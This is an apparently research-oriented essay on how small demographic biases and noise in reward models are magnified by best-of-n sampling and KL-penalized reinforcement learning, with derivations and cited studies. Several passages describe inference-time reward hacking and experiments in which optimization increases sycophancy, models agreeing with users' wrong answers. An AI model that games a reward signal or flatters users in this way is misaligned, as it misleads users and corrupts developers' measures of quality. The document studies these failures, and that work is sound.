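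| Ghazaryan and Dönmez, gender stereotypes, five models | Response | 0.05 to 0.43 | Paired effect size, from win rates |
| Ghazaryan and Dönmez, racial stereotypes, five models | Response | −0.45 to 0 | Paired effect size, from win rates |

For offsets on the response, a d between 0.1 and 0.5 is a reasonable working range for the more strongly biased models. The average bias against a group can also be close to zero, as it is in the human-written dialect pairs.

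### Accuracy for different groups of users

Offsets are easier to measure than reliability because measuring them doesn't require knowing how good each response is. Most studies come closest to measuring reliability when they report a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses that people have judged. If both responses in a pair come from the same group, the offset cancels, so a drop in accuracy suggests noisier scores.

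Mire and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on African American English, with average accuracy falling from 78% to 74%. The loss ranged from 1 to 7 points across the 17 models and was significant for 12 of them. If proxy reward and true quality follow a joint normal distribution and the pairs are random draws, the average loss is equivalent to a fall in their correlation from 0.77 to 0.68. Best-of-16 would then produce a benefit gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. Both correlations are probably too high for candidates from a single model, because benchmark pairs are not random draws and many compare a strong model's response with a weak one's.

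Some individual failures are serious. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred a response that gave out a PIN when the prompt and responses were in African American English. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain too little African American English, which may explain part of the loss.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured how often nine reward models ranked chatbot responses in the same order as the people who had rated them. The ratings came from conversations with more than 1,500 participants around the world, whom they grouped by nine attributes. For each attribute, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The median gap across the models was about 10 percentage points for religion, 6 for ethnicity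 and for location, and 2 for gender.

A gap of 6 points implies a difference in correlation of about 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the overall level of agreement. But the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups exaggerates the true difference, because chance raises measured agreement for some groups and lowers it for others, especially groups with few participants. One model had a 10-point gap for religion that was not statistically significant, while its 8-point gap for ethnicity was. Some groups may also rate less consistently than others, which would lower agreement with them even if the reward model were equally good for everyone.

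Li and colleagues also scored answers that GPT-4o gave to controversial questions as a member of each group, which places the group in the response. Non-religious perspectives scored higher on average than those of any religious group, and White perspectives higher than those of any other ethnic group. However, the averages are in raw reward units, and the answers are GPT-4o's impressions of what such people think, so a low score could reflect a clumsy impersonation.

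Yang compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 American demographic groups. She turned each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and measured how close these were to each group's actual answers. Overall closeness depended mostly on the model, but the models were more consistent in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The rankings were most similar for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that reward models reflect the views of educated elites.

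The consistency matters because different reward models may share an error. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the field averages of five other models correlating above 0.8 with Nemotron's. Whether a model preferred male or female pronouns, however, varied. Averaging the scores of several reward models could reduce errors that differ between models, but it would leave the shared ones in place.

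None of these studies directly measures the spread of scoring errors. Accuracy can be lower for one group because the scores are noisier, because the group's responses differ less in quality, or because the human labels are less reliable. To separate these causes, an auditor would need several responses to each prompt from every group, with repeated quality ratings by people who know the group's language and preferences. The same data would also show whether one group's scores are compressed into a narrower range, which cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

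## The optimizer's curse when candidates belong to different groups

Someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of three such draws averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

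In the general proof, i is the chosen option and j is the truly best one. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, since the decision-maker chose i, but the true value of i is at most that of j. The overestimate of i is therefore at least as large as the overestimate of j, which averages zero.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching 2.04 with 30 equally good ones. Real differences between the options reduce it, but by less than the original paper reported. In their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

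Best-of-n sampling takes the highest of n estimates, so it has the same problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an auction in which the winning bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. When the group is the user's, all candidates share it, and the overestimate is larger for the group with less reliable scores. For the two groups of users whose proxy rewards correlate with true quality at 0.7 and 0.6, the winner of best-of-100 scores too high by 1.8 and 2.7 standard deviations of true quality, respectively.

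The optimizer's curse describes how much the winner's score overstates its quality, not which candidate wins. If responses in two dialects are equally good and the reward model makes the same kind of errors on both, the winner is overrated on average, but each dialect wins in proportion to its share of the candidates.

### How an offset changes who wins

Let g be 1 for responses that belong to a group and 0 for the rest. Since the winner's score quantile u has density n × u^(n−1), best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by that factor, which averages 1 over the starting model's responses. Averaging g with and without the factor and taking the difference gives the covariance rule of Shapira and colleagues:

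change in the group's share = n × Cov(g, u^(n−1))

If q(u) is the group's share of responses at score quantile u, its share of winners is the integral of q(u) × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the same integral in *Whether or Where?*, with true quality in place of group membership. They point out that the relevant range is narrow, with about half of the weight on the top 1% of scores at n = 64.

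Suppose two equally good groups each supply half of the candidates. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model gives one group a bonus of 0.2. At a score of x, measured from the other group's average, the odds that a response belongs to the favored group are e^(0.2x − 0.02). These odds rise with x, and winners tend to have higher scores when n is larger, so the favored group's share of winners grows with n. Numerical integration gives a share of 59% at n = 16, 62% at n = 100 and 66% at n = 1,000.

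The favored group's share of winners grows slowly with n, because the highest of n normal draws rises about as fast as the square root of log n. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 takes over 60 times as much computation and adds 7 percentage points to that share. For the favored group to reach 90% of winners, n would have to be about 10^27.

The bonus also lowers the quality of the winning candidates. If half of the variance in scores within each group reflects true quality, the true quality of a winner from the favored group is, on average, 0.1 lower than that of a winner from the other group with the same score.

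In an experiment on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that the gap in average score between two groups of responses predicted which group became more common under best-of-n sampling. For each of many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n sampling to responses from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. The average gap may not predict the direction of change when the groups' score distributions have different shapes.

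### A group with noisier scores

Suppose there is no offset, but the reward model's errors are more spread out for one group than for the other. Two groups of responses to the same prompt compete with each other and have the same distribution of true quality, and their correlations are again 0.7 and 0.6. The noisier group's scores are then about 17% more spread out, so it has more of the very high scores and more of the very low ones.

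The table compares this with the offset. In the last column, the less noisy group has a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations of its own scores, so the two kinds of error favor different groups.

| n | Favored group's share, offset of 0.2 only | Noisier group's share, no offset | Noisier group's share, offset of 0.2 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| 16 | 59% | 59% | 51% |
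| 100 | 62% | 70% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 82% | 71% |

With two draws, noise has no effect on the shares, because a response from either group is equally likely to have the higher score. At n = 16 the difference in spread affects the shares as much as the offset does, and at larger n it affects them more. An auditor who compared average scores would find no gap between the groups in the third column, and in the fourth would find a gap in favor of the group that ends up being selected less often.

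The reason is that an offset multiplies the odds at score x by a factor that grows like e^(dx), where d is the offset, while a difference in spread multiplies them by a factor that grows like e^(cx²), where c depends on the two spreads. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derived this result for correct and incorrect answers to a problem. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have more varied scores, best-of-n first improves accuracy and then ruins it. They estimate the number of draws at which the wider group catches up as

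n* = exp(d² / (2 × (difference in spread)²))

where the spreads are the standard deviations of the two groups' scores. The formula is a rough guide that can be far too low. For the last column of the table it gives 2, while integration puts the point where the noisier group reaches half of the winners at about a dozen draws. If the noisier group's scores were only 5% more spread out, the formula would give about 3,000, and integration gives tens of thousands. An offset of 0.2 would then matter more than the difference in spread at any n that developers normally use.

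Gui and colleagues prove that a best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than the curve q(u) behind it. For two normal distributions, q(u) turns at most once, so a group that has started to regain ground as n grows will keep gaining. (Khalaf and colleagues state that there is never more than one turn for any bounded measure of quality. That is too strong, since a quality curve with several well-separated turns can pass them on to the best-of-n result.)

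Earlier research on hiring and admissions reached the same conclusion about noisy scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast et al., 2020) models a selector who sees each applicant's true quality plus unbiased noise, with more noise for one group, and takes the highest scores regardless of group. The noisier group has the higher success rate when fewer than half of the applicants can succeed, and the lower rate when more than half can, because large negative errors then push more of its members below the cutoff. Best-of-n accepts one candidate in n, so for n above 2 it selects fewer than half and favors the noisier group in this model.

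A selector who knew how noisy each group's scores were would instead favor the less noisy group, because the best estimate of a candidate's quality shrinks the score toward the average, and shrinks it more when the score is less reliable. Emelianov and colleagues show that under strict selection, this optimal rule selects a smaller share of the noisier group than of the other group. In the example with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, switching from raw scores to the optimal rule swaps the two groups' shares of the wins. At n = 100, the noisier group's share falls from 70% to 30%.

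Emelianov and colleagues also prove that selecting at equal success rates across groups always yields higher average quality than selecting by raw score. In the example, the true quality of the best-of-100 winner averages 1.56 standard deviations above the mean when responses are compared by raw score, 1.63 when they are compared by rank within their own group, and 1.65 under the optimal rule. Equalizing success rates this way therefore achieves most of the possible improvement without knowing the true reliabilities.

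That result assumes that each score is true quality plus noise. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 theory of statistical discrimination, employers know that a test is less reliable for one group, so they give that group's scores less weight. Strong applicants from that group then lose out to equally strong applicants from other groups, even though the employers' estimates are right on average.

A reward model could resemble either case. If it has overfitted a small number of comparisons involving a dialect, extra noise will spread out its scores for that dialect. If it cannot tell which responses in the dialect people prefer, training pushes it toward small score differences, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Its scores for the dialect will then bunch together, and responses in the dialect will be selected too rarely. Mire and colleagues measured lower accuracy on African American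 English, which is compatible with both cases. Comparing the spread of scores within each dialect, over many responses to the same prompts, would show which case applies and would not require quality ratings.

### What the tails change

These results assume normal distributions, and that assumption matters most at the highest scores. Suppose two groups' scores have the same density f, except that one group's scores are shifted up by d. The odds that a response with score x belongs to the favored group are f(x − d) / f(x), so the effect of stricter selection depends on how quickly f falls at high scores.

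An offset lowers a group's share of winners most when scores have a ceiling. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model measures it perfectly except that it deducts 0.02 (0.07 standard deviations) from one of two equally common groups. The penalized group's share of winners is then almost exactly 0.5 × 0.99^n, which is 43% at n = 16 and 18% at n = 100. If scores were normally distributed, an offset of the same relative size would leave the group with 46% at n = 100. Near a ceiling, many candidates are almost equally good, so a tiny deduction can decide which one wins. Small offsets may therefore matter more on easy prompts, where most responses are close to the best possible, than on hard ones.

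A fixed bonus has less effect when scores have heavier tails. If scores follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations raises the favored group's share of winners to 57%, and drawing more candidates doesn't raise it further. If the tails follow a power law, the odds return to even as n grows, because the bonus is negligible compared with extreme scores.

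When scores follow a power law, a difference in spread instead gives one group an advantage that levels off as the number of candidates grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study a hiring committee that divides the potential of every applicant from one group by a constant β. They assume that potential follows a power law, as lifetime citation counts approximately do. For groups of equal size, the odds against the penalized group approach β raised to the power of the tail exponent as the number of applicants grows. With an exponent of 3 and the 17% difference in spread used above, the group with the wider scores levels off at about 61% of the wins. With normal scores, its share would exceed 80% at n = 1,000 and keep rising toward 100%.

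Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that when potential has an upper limit, a committee choosing two finalists from a large enough pool, with equally many applicants from each group, always does better on average by reserving one place for the penalized group. This fits the example with the ceiling, where the penalized group has many excellent members but they almost never rank first.

Heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the benefit of selection, even though they might seem to protect groups from offsets. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. With normal errors, the winner's expected quality keeps rising toward the maximum as the number of draws grows. With Laplace errors it levels off below the maximum, and with heavier tails it eventually falls back to the average of an unselected response. In their simulations with heavy-tailed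 errors, quality peaked and then fell within 512 draws unless the tails were only slightly heavier than normal.

Normal errors can lead to even worse results if their size depends on response quality. Gui and colleagues show that when the errors are largest for the worst responses, taking enough draws pushes the winner's quality below that of a random response. In one simulation with such a decline, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. In the same way, a group whose responses are worse and scored with larger errors would make up most of the winners as the number of draws grew.

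Measurements so far point to fairly light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used an optimization method to search for extreme scores and found the tested reward models consistent with light-tailed error. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with up to 32 responses per prompt, and found few declines in quality, all in code generation. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the expected reward under best-of-n grows at most like a power of log n for a broad class of distributions, which rules out the most severe failures possible with reinforcement learning.

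The normal examples are therefore a sensible default for ordinary values of n. But none of these tests separates responses by social group. If only a small group had a heavy tail, the overall distribution could still look light-tailed, and with enough draws the selected response would nearly always come from that group.

### Errors in rare regions

When n is large, a group with a few extreme scores can win more often than a group with a much higher average. Shapira and colleagues give an example for reinforcement learning that is easy to adapt to best-of-n. Suppose groups A and B are equally common. Every response from A scores 1, while responses from B score 0, except for one in 50, which scores 2. A's average score is then 25 times B's. A's share of winners rises from 50% at n = 1 to 90% at n = 4, then falls to 85% at n = 16 and 37% at n = 100, because a hundred draws usually include at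 least one of B's high scorers.

If a reward model's highest scores are mistakes, the model can be accurate almost everywhere and still fail under selection. The simplest example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) is a treatment whose benefit rises in a straight line with its size until just short of the maximum, then drops to zero. A straight line fits the data almost perfectly because the drop affects such a narrow range. The line is highest at the maximum, so anyone who optimizes against it chooses a treatment with no benefit.

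Their second example doesn't depend on such a cliff. Suppose officials assign refugees to two cities and have sent nearly everyone to city B. Some trait, such as education, helps people find work equally in both cities. In the data, almost everyone with the trait is in city B, so a model can't separate the trait's general effect from an effect specific to that city. Regularization, the standard penalty on large coefficients, makes the model split the effect evenly between the two. Its predictions are right for city B, but for city A it includes only half the trait's true effect, so its predictions are too high for people who have little of the trait. The average error is tiny because few people in the data were sent to A, but an optimizer will send those people there for a predicted benefit that doesn't exist.

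Bastani and colleagues tested this on simulated refugee data with 43 locations, built so that no assignment could improve employment. The standard method is to train a model, optimize against it and evaluate the result with a model. Here it estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% claimed in published studies of refugee matching. Training a separate model on fresh data for the evaluation doesn't solve the problem, because regularization biases both models in the same direction. By the same reasoning, a second reward model trained on similar comparisons could make the same mistakes as the first and so fail to detect them.

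Such errors can easily arise for a minority group, and Bastani and colleagues mention a rare country of origin as an example. A group's rarity in the training data makes large errors possible, but whether selection favors or disfavors the group depends on the direction of the error among its best-scoring responses.

Suppose first that 1% of candidates have some group-linked feature, and that the reward model scores them 3 standard deviations too high for it but scores everything else perfectly. This error lowers the reward model's accuracy on random pairs of responses by less than 1 percentage point. But it raises the share of winners with the feature from 1% to about 13% at n = 16, 49% at n = 100 and 96% at n = 1,000. The statements of identity that Kumar and colleagues tested may be such a feature. They are rare in chatbot answers, and the reward model usually favored answers that contained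 one, though that doesn't establish a bonus of 3 standard deviations.

The refugee example suggests a different outcome for dialects. If nearly all the training comparisons are in standard English, a regularized reward model may learn to reward clarity partly in any dialect and partly only in standard English. It would then reward clear dialect responses too little and penalize confusing ones too little, so dialect scores would span a narrower range. Weak dialect responses would be overrated, as the people sent to city A were, but best-of-n rarely picks weak responses. Strong dialect responses would be underrated, so best-of-n would pass over them. In an extreme case where the dialect's scores have half their proper spread, a dialect that makes up 10% of candidates would win only about 1% of the time at n = 16. Simply deducting points for dialect has a similar effect.

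Overrating a feature is easier to notice than underrating a group, because the overrated feature shows up in the outputs, where users and developers can see it and complain. An underrated group that supplied only 1% of the candidates can vanish from the outputs completely while their composition shifts by just one percentage point. If developers then collect new comparisons from the optimized outputs, the reward model gets even fewer examples for learning to score the group correctly.

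The number of draws limits how often an overrated group can win. A response can win only if the starting model produces it, so a group with probability p under that model can supply at most 1 − (1 − p)^n of the winners when each winner is chosen from n draws. At n = 30, near the upper end of ordinary rejection sampling, a group that makes up one in 1,000 responses can supply at most 3% of winners, however much the reward model overrates it. For a group that makes up one in 100 responses, the limit is 26%. Gui and colleagues prove a similar bound for errors confined to a small fraction of the highest scores.

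## Why reinforcement learning can enlarge a small score gap further

Best-of-n sampling can only return responses that the starting model produces within n draws, and even 1,000 draws give less than 6 nats of KL divergence from that model. Reinforcement learning can go much further because it changes the model's probabilities, and the changed model then generates the next candidates. The two methods enlarge a score gap by nearly the same amount at equal KL, but reinforcement learning can reach 10 or 50 nats, which would take an impractical number of draws with best-of-n.

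### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the optimum given earlier reweights the starting model π₀ by the exponential of β times the score:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(βr(y))

The proof that this maximizes expected proxy reward minus (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀) takes three steps:

1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + log Z].
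2. Substituting this into the objective, for any π whatever, cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)].
3. Log Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at π*.

This reweighting is an exponential tilt. If one response scores a point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e^β.

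Shapira and colleagues use the tilt to find how the frequency of any trait changes. Let g be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's new frequency is the starting model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the average of e^(βr), subtracting the old frequency leaves a covariance:

change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

With two groups of responses, let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) within each group, and let p be the first group's starting share. The covariance formula becomes

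change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

or, in terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

If the groups' scores have the same distribution except for an offset d, then m₁ = e^(βd)m₀, so the tilt multiplies the favored group's odds by e^(βd). This factor does not depend on the shape of the distribution, whereas the effect of an offset under best-of-n depends on the tails.

### From a slight preference among judges to a large one in outputs

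The odds formula can be used to trace a bias from the judges to the outputs. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices exactly, the gap in average score between two groups of responses equals the average log-odds that judges prefer a response from the first group to one from the second.

Suppose two groups of responses are equally good and equally common, and judges choose the first group's response 51% of the time. The score gap is log(51/49), or 0.04. At β = 1, the optimized model also gives responses from the first group 51% of the time. This rises to 60% at β = 10 and 88% at β = 50. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 51-to-49 split to illustrate training without any penalty, where the optimal model always gives the majority's choice.

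Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty weight of 0.02, which corresponds to a β of 50 if the scores are not rescaled. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at this β would be 1,250 nats from the starting model, and their 600 training steps would probably stop far short of it. When the penalty is this weak, the KL divergence a run reaches is a better measure of its optimization pressure than β.

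### The same offset in units of KL

Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation s moves its mean up by βs² and leaves its shape unchanged. The KL divergence is then K = (βs)² / 2, so βs = √(2K). If d is the offset in standard deviations, the log-odds of the favored group rise by

d × √(2K)

The table illustrates this formula for two groups that each start with half of the responses. It assumes that both groups are equally good, that their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that training reaches the exact optimum for the prompt.

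| KL, in nats | Draws needed for best-of-n to reach this KL | Favored group's share, d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | About 60,000 | 61% | 71% | 90% |
| 50 | About 10²² | 73% | 88% | 99% |

The formula leaves out the KL needed to change the groups' shares, which is at most log 2 (0.69 nats). Its results are close to those for best-of-n. For example, at 5.9 nats, the KL of best-of-1,000, the formula gives 67% for an offset of 0.2, while integration gives 66%.

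For a real training run, these shares are probably too high at a given KL, because part of the model's change may be unrelated to reward. The log-odds also grow only with the square root of the KL, so doubling the effect of an offset takes four times the KL.

At the same KL, tilting reduces the penalized group's share more when scores have a ceiling than when they are normal. In the earlier example with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, a deduction of 0.02 left the group with 18% of the winners under best-of-100. Tilting those scores with β = 100 gives a KL of about 3.9 nats, close to that of best-of-100, and leaves the group with 12%. If scores were normal, an offset of the same relative size would leave it with about 45% at that KL. The factor e^(βd) is the same for every distribution, but near a ceiling a large β produces very little KL.

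### Unequal spread grows faster than an offset

For a group whose scores r are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of e^(βr) is e^(βμ + β²s²/2). Because the exponent multiplies the mean by β and the variance by β²/2, a difference in spread between groups has a larger effect than a difference in means once the optimization pressure β is high enough.

The next table compares an offset of 0.2 with a 10% larger spread, again for two equally good and equally common groups with normally distributed scores. β is in units of the smaller spread. In the last column, the group with the larger spread also has 0.2 deducted from its scores.

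| β | Favored group's share, offset of 0.2 only | Wider group's share, equal means | Wider group's share, with a deduction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 69% | 84% | 71% |
| 6 | 77% | 98% | 93% |

At β = 2, the KL divergence is about 2 nats, and the offset and the difference in spread have the same effect. At β = 4, the KL divergence is 8 nats for the offset and nearly 10 for the difference in spread, and the group with the wider spread makes up most of the outputs.

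The larger figures for spread should be read with more caution than those for the offset, because they depend on scores staying normally distributed far into the tail. At β = 4 the average score after training is at least 4 standard deviations above the starting average, a level the starting model reaches about once in 30,000 responses. An auditor who scored a few hundred responses could estimate each group's spread, but could not tell whether the scores were still normally distributed that far out. If one group's scores had a ceiling at 3 standard deviations, the last rows of the table would be wrong.

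### Why the direction can reverse

In the last column, the wider group's share falls at first and then rises. The gap in average score reliably predicts the direction of change only when pressure is weak. By expanding the exponential, Shapira and colleagues show that for small β, the change in share is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the gap in average score.

As the optimization pressure β increases, a trait's frequency changes at a rate exactly equal to the covariance between the trait and the score under the current tilted distribution. With two groups, one group's share therefore rises as long as its average score is higher than the other's among the responses the tilted model gives at that β.

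The earlier example of a group with rare high scores shows the reversal. Every response from group A scores 1, while one in 50 responses from group B scores 2 and the rest score 0. As β rises from zero, A's share grows from 50% to a peak of 78% at β = 1.9. By then the tilt has made high-scoring responses common enough within group B to raise its average score to 1, equal to A's. A's share then declines, falling below half at β = 3.9.

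The group that scores higher on average on the starting model's responses can score lower later in training. A developer can check for this by sampling responses from the model partway through the run and comparing the groups' average scores again.

A group's win rate, or how often judges prefer its responses, can also be misleading. Shapira and colleagues prove that a group can win most of its comparisons with another group and still have the lower average score, because a few near-certain losses outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose group B's responses all score 0. Judges prefer 90% of group A's responses to B's with a probability of 60%, and the other 10% with a probability of 1%. A wins 54% of the comparisons, yet its average score is about 0.09 lower than B's. Under very weak pressure A's share falls slightly, but above a β of about 0.1 it rises, because the tilt soon removes A's few bad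 responses and the rest all score above B's. In this case the win rate predicts the outcome better than the average score does.

### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested this mechanism on sycophancy, a trait unrelated to demographics, and found that the sign of the average score gap predicted the direction of change under best-of-n. Agreement scored higher on a similar proportion of prompts in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the larger models offered no protection.

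The measured gaps may partly reflect tone. The researchers obtained agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's stance and never admit that it could be wrong, and corrections by instructing the model to put accuracy first. Reward models could have favored the encouraging style of the agreeing answers, and the comparison did not control for length or sentiment. But the best-of-n responses came from another model without these instructions and still moved in the predicted direction.

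The evidence on reinforcement learning itself is thinner. A model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, agreed with users' mistakes more often than it did before training. This result pools all the prompts, and on most of them agreement scored lower on average. Under the theory, sycophancy can still rise overall, for instance if the gaps in its favor are larger, but an overall rise is weak evidence for a prediction about individual prompts. None of these results tests whether the change is as large as the factor e^(βd) predicts.

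### One model for all prompts

The tilt formula treats each prompt as a separate problem. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes dialect less likely in one answer can also make it less likely in others. Elle's comparison of parameter updates suggests that training on one prompt strongly affects answers to others, since even unrelated problems produced fairly similar updates.

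In an extreme case, training could only shift the log-odds of a dialect response by the same amount on every prompt. If the dialect starts with the same share of responses on every prompt, the optimal shift is β times the average score gap across prompts. A gap of 0.4 on half of the prompts and none on the rest would have the same effect as a gap of 0.2 on all of them, and gaps in opposite directions would offset each other.

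Real models fall between this case and complete independence. They can easily distinguish a story about a nurse from one about an engineer, so opposite gender stereotypes for the two occupations need not cancel out. But a penalty on dialect that comes mostly from formal prompts could also affect casual conversation, where some of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed were more open to dialect.

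### What normalization removes and what it enlarges

Many developers normalize scores during training, and the effect on group biases depends on which scores they normalize together. Subtracting one average from a whole batch and dividing by one standard deviation has the same effect as changing β for all prompts, and doesn't alter the comparison between groups.

Lamparth and colleagues' run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and normalizes their scores. It subtracts the average score from each one and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes any constant that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt, which would not affect the exact optimum anyway. If responses to the same prompt are in two dialects, any score offset between the dialects remains.

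Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores can make such an offset much larger, and the effect is greatest on prompts where the responses differ little in other ways. Suppose the reward model deducts 0.1 from every dialect response. If the scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, the normalized deduction is 0.05, and a tilt of β = 4 reduces the share of dialect responses from 50% to 45%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the normalized deduction is 0.5, and the same tilt reduces the share to 12%. Without normalization, the share would fall to 40% on both prompts.

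In the extreme case where dialect is the only thing that separates the scores and half of the responses use the penalized dialect, the standard deviation is half the deduction, so the normalized gap is 2 however small the deduction is. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but this limits the effect only for extremely small gaps. Because the algorithm recalculates the standard deviation from the current model's responses, the normalized gap grows further as one dialect takes over and the scores become more alike.

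The same division can help when the groups are *users*, because it equalizes the KL on every prompt when scores are normally distributed. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, if the second group's scores are compressed, the division raises that group's gain from 73% to 86% of the first group's. But if the second group's scores are noisier instead, the division lowers that figure from 100% to 86%.

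### How quickly the groups' shares change

The tilt formula describes the end point of training, but not how long training takes to get there. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores among the starting model's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. An eightfold reduction in V therefore doubles the bound. Low variance slows training because the gradient almost vanishes when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that the model being trained is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. In their experiments, training on a proxy with a higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

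The theorem concerns the average over all prompts, so it doesn't establish how fast a model improves for one group in a mixed run. But low reward variance also means a small gradient on each individual prompt. If a reward model gives similar scores to different responses in a dialect, prompts that call for those responses contribute little to the updates, and a run of fixed length can end before the model has improved much on them. Normalizing rewards within each prompt counteracts this.

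Training also changes the frequency of rare traits slowly. In the simplest model of training, with one adjustable parameter for each of two responses, the log-odds of a response change at a rate of 2p(1 − p)d, where p is its probability and d is the score gap. The log-odds of a response that starts at 1% therefore change about 25 times more slowly at first than those of one that starts at 50%, although at the optimum the odds of both change by the same factor. Stopping early would limit the growth of a rare group that the reward model overrates. More fundamentally, training can reinforce only responses that the model produces, and a run with a few samples per prompt may never produce the rare ones.

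### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in several rounds. If each round starts from the previous round's model and penalizes distance from that model, the tilts multiply. Two rounds at tilt strength β give

π₂ ∝ π₁ e^(βr) ∝ π₀ e^(2βr)

which is one round at 2β. With normal scores, four rounds of 2 nats each end up 32 nats from the original model, not 8, because the distance grows with the square of β. An offset of 0.2 then gives the favored group 83% of outputs, compared with 60% after the first round. If every round instead penalizes distance from the original model, the optimum stays at π₀ e^(βr) and nothing compounds.

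Rejection sampling also compounds over repeated rounds. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected responses exactly, four rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-65,536, which is about 10 nats of KL divergence from the original model. At that point, an offset of 0.2 gives the favored group about 70% of outputs, even though the four rounds use only 64 draws per prompt.

Training a fresh reward model for each round reduces independent errors relative to shared ones. The final distribution depends on the sum of the scores from all the rounds. Over four rounds, an offset that every reward model shares grows to four times its original size, while independent errors with the same spread in each round add up to a total with only twice that spread. The bias therefore doubles relative to the noise. Yang found that different reward models tend to match the same demographic groups best,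 which is a reason to expect some shared offsets.

In 1996 Martell, Lane and Emrich studied this kind of accumulation in promotions by simulating a company with eight levels, where a small gender bias in performance ratings affected who moved up. According to *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page from an online statistics text, a bias that accounted for 1% of the variance produced large differences in the proportions of men and women at the higher levels. With equal numbers of men and women, 1% of the variance corresponds to an offset of 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in the examples here.

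Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, extended the model by replacing the general bias with six specific ones, such as giving women less credit for a successful project. They set the share of variance in credit due to gender at 2.2%, which corresponds to an offset of 0.3. Men came to dominate the upper levels, even though half of all new hires were women and women's projects succeeded as often as men's. Small biases that applied often did most to shape the whole hierarchy. Unequal access to career-making projects, which counted three times as much as ordinary ones, affected the top but was too rare to change every level.

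Other simulations show limits to this result. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 model and found that its effect requires decades of typical promotion cycles, equal variances for men and women, and employees who leave at random at a low, constant rate. When they let the variances differ, the difference in variance often had a larger cumulative effect than a difference in means, as with the exponential tilt. Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, found that even a 5% bias alone left women with more than their target of 17% of upper-level positions. When they combined the bias with a division between line and staff jobs, women held only 5% of chief executive posts in large companies.

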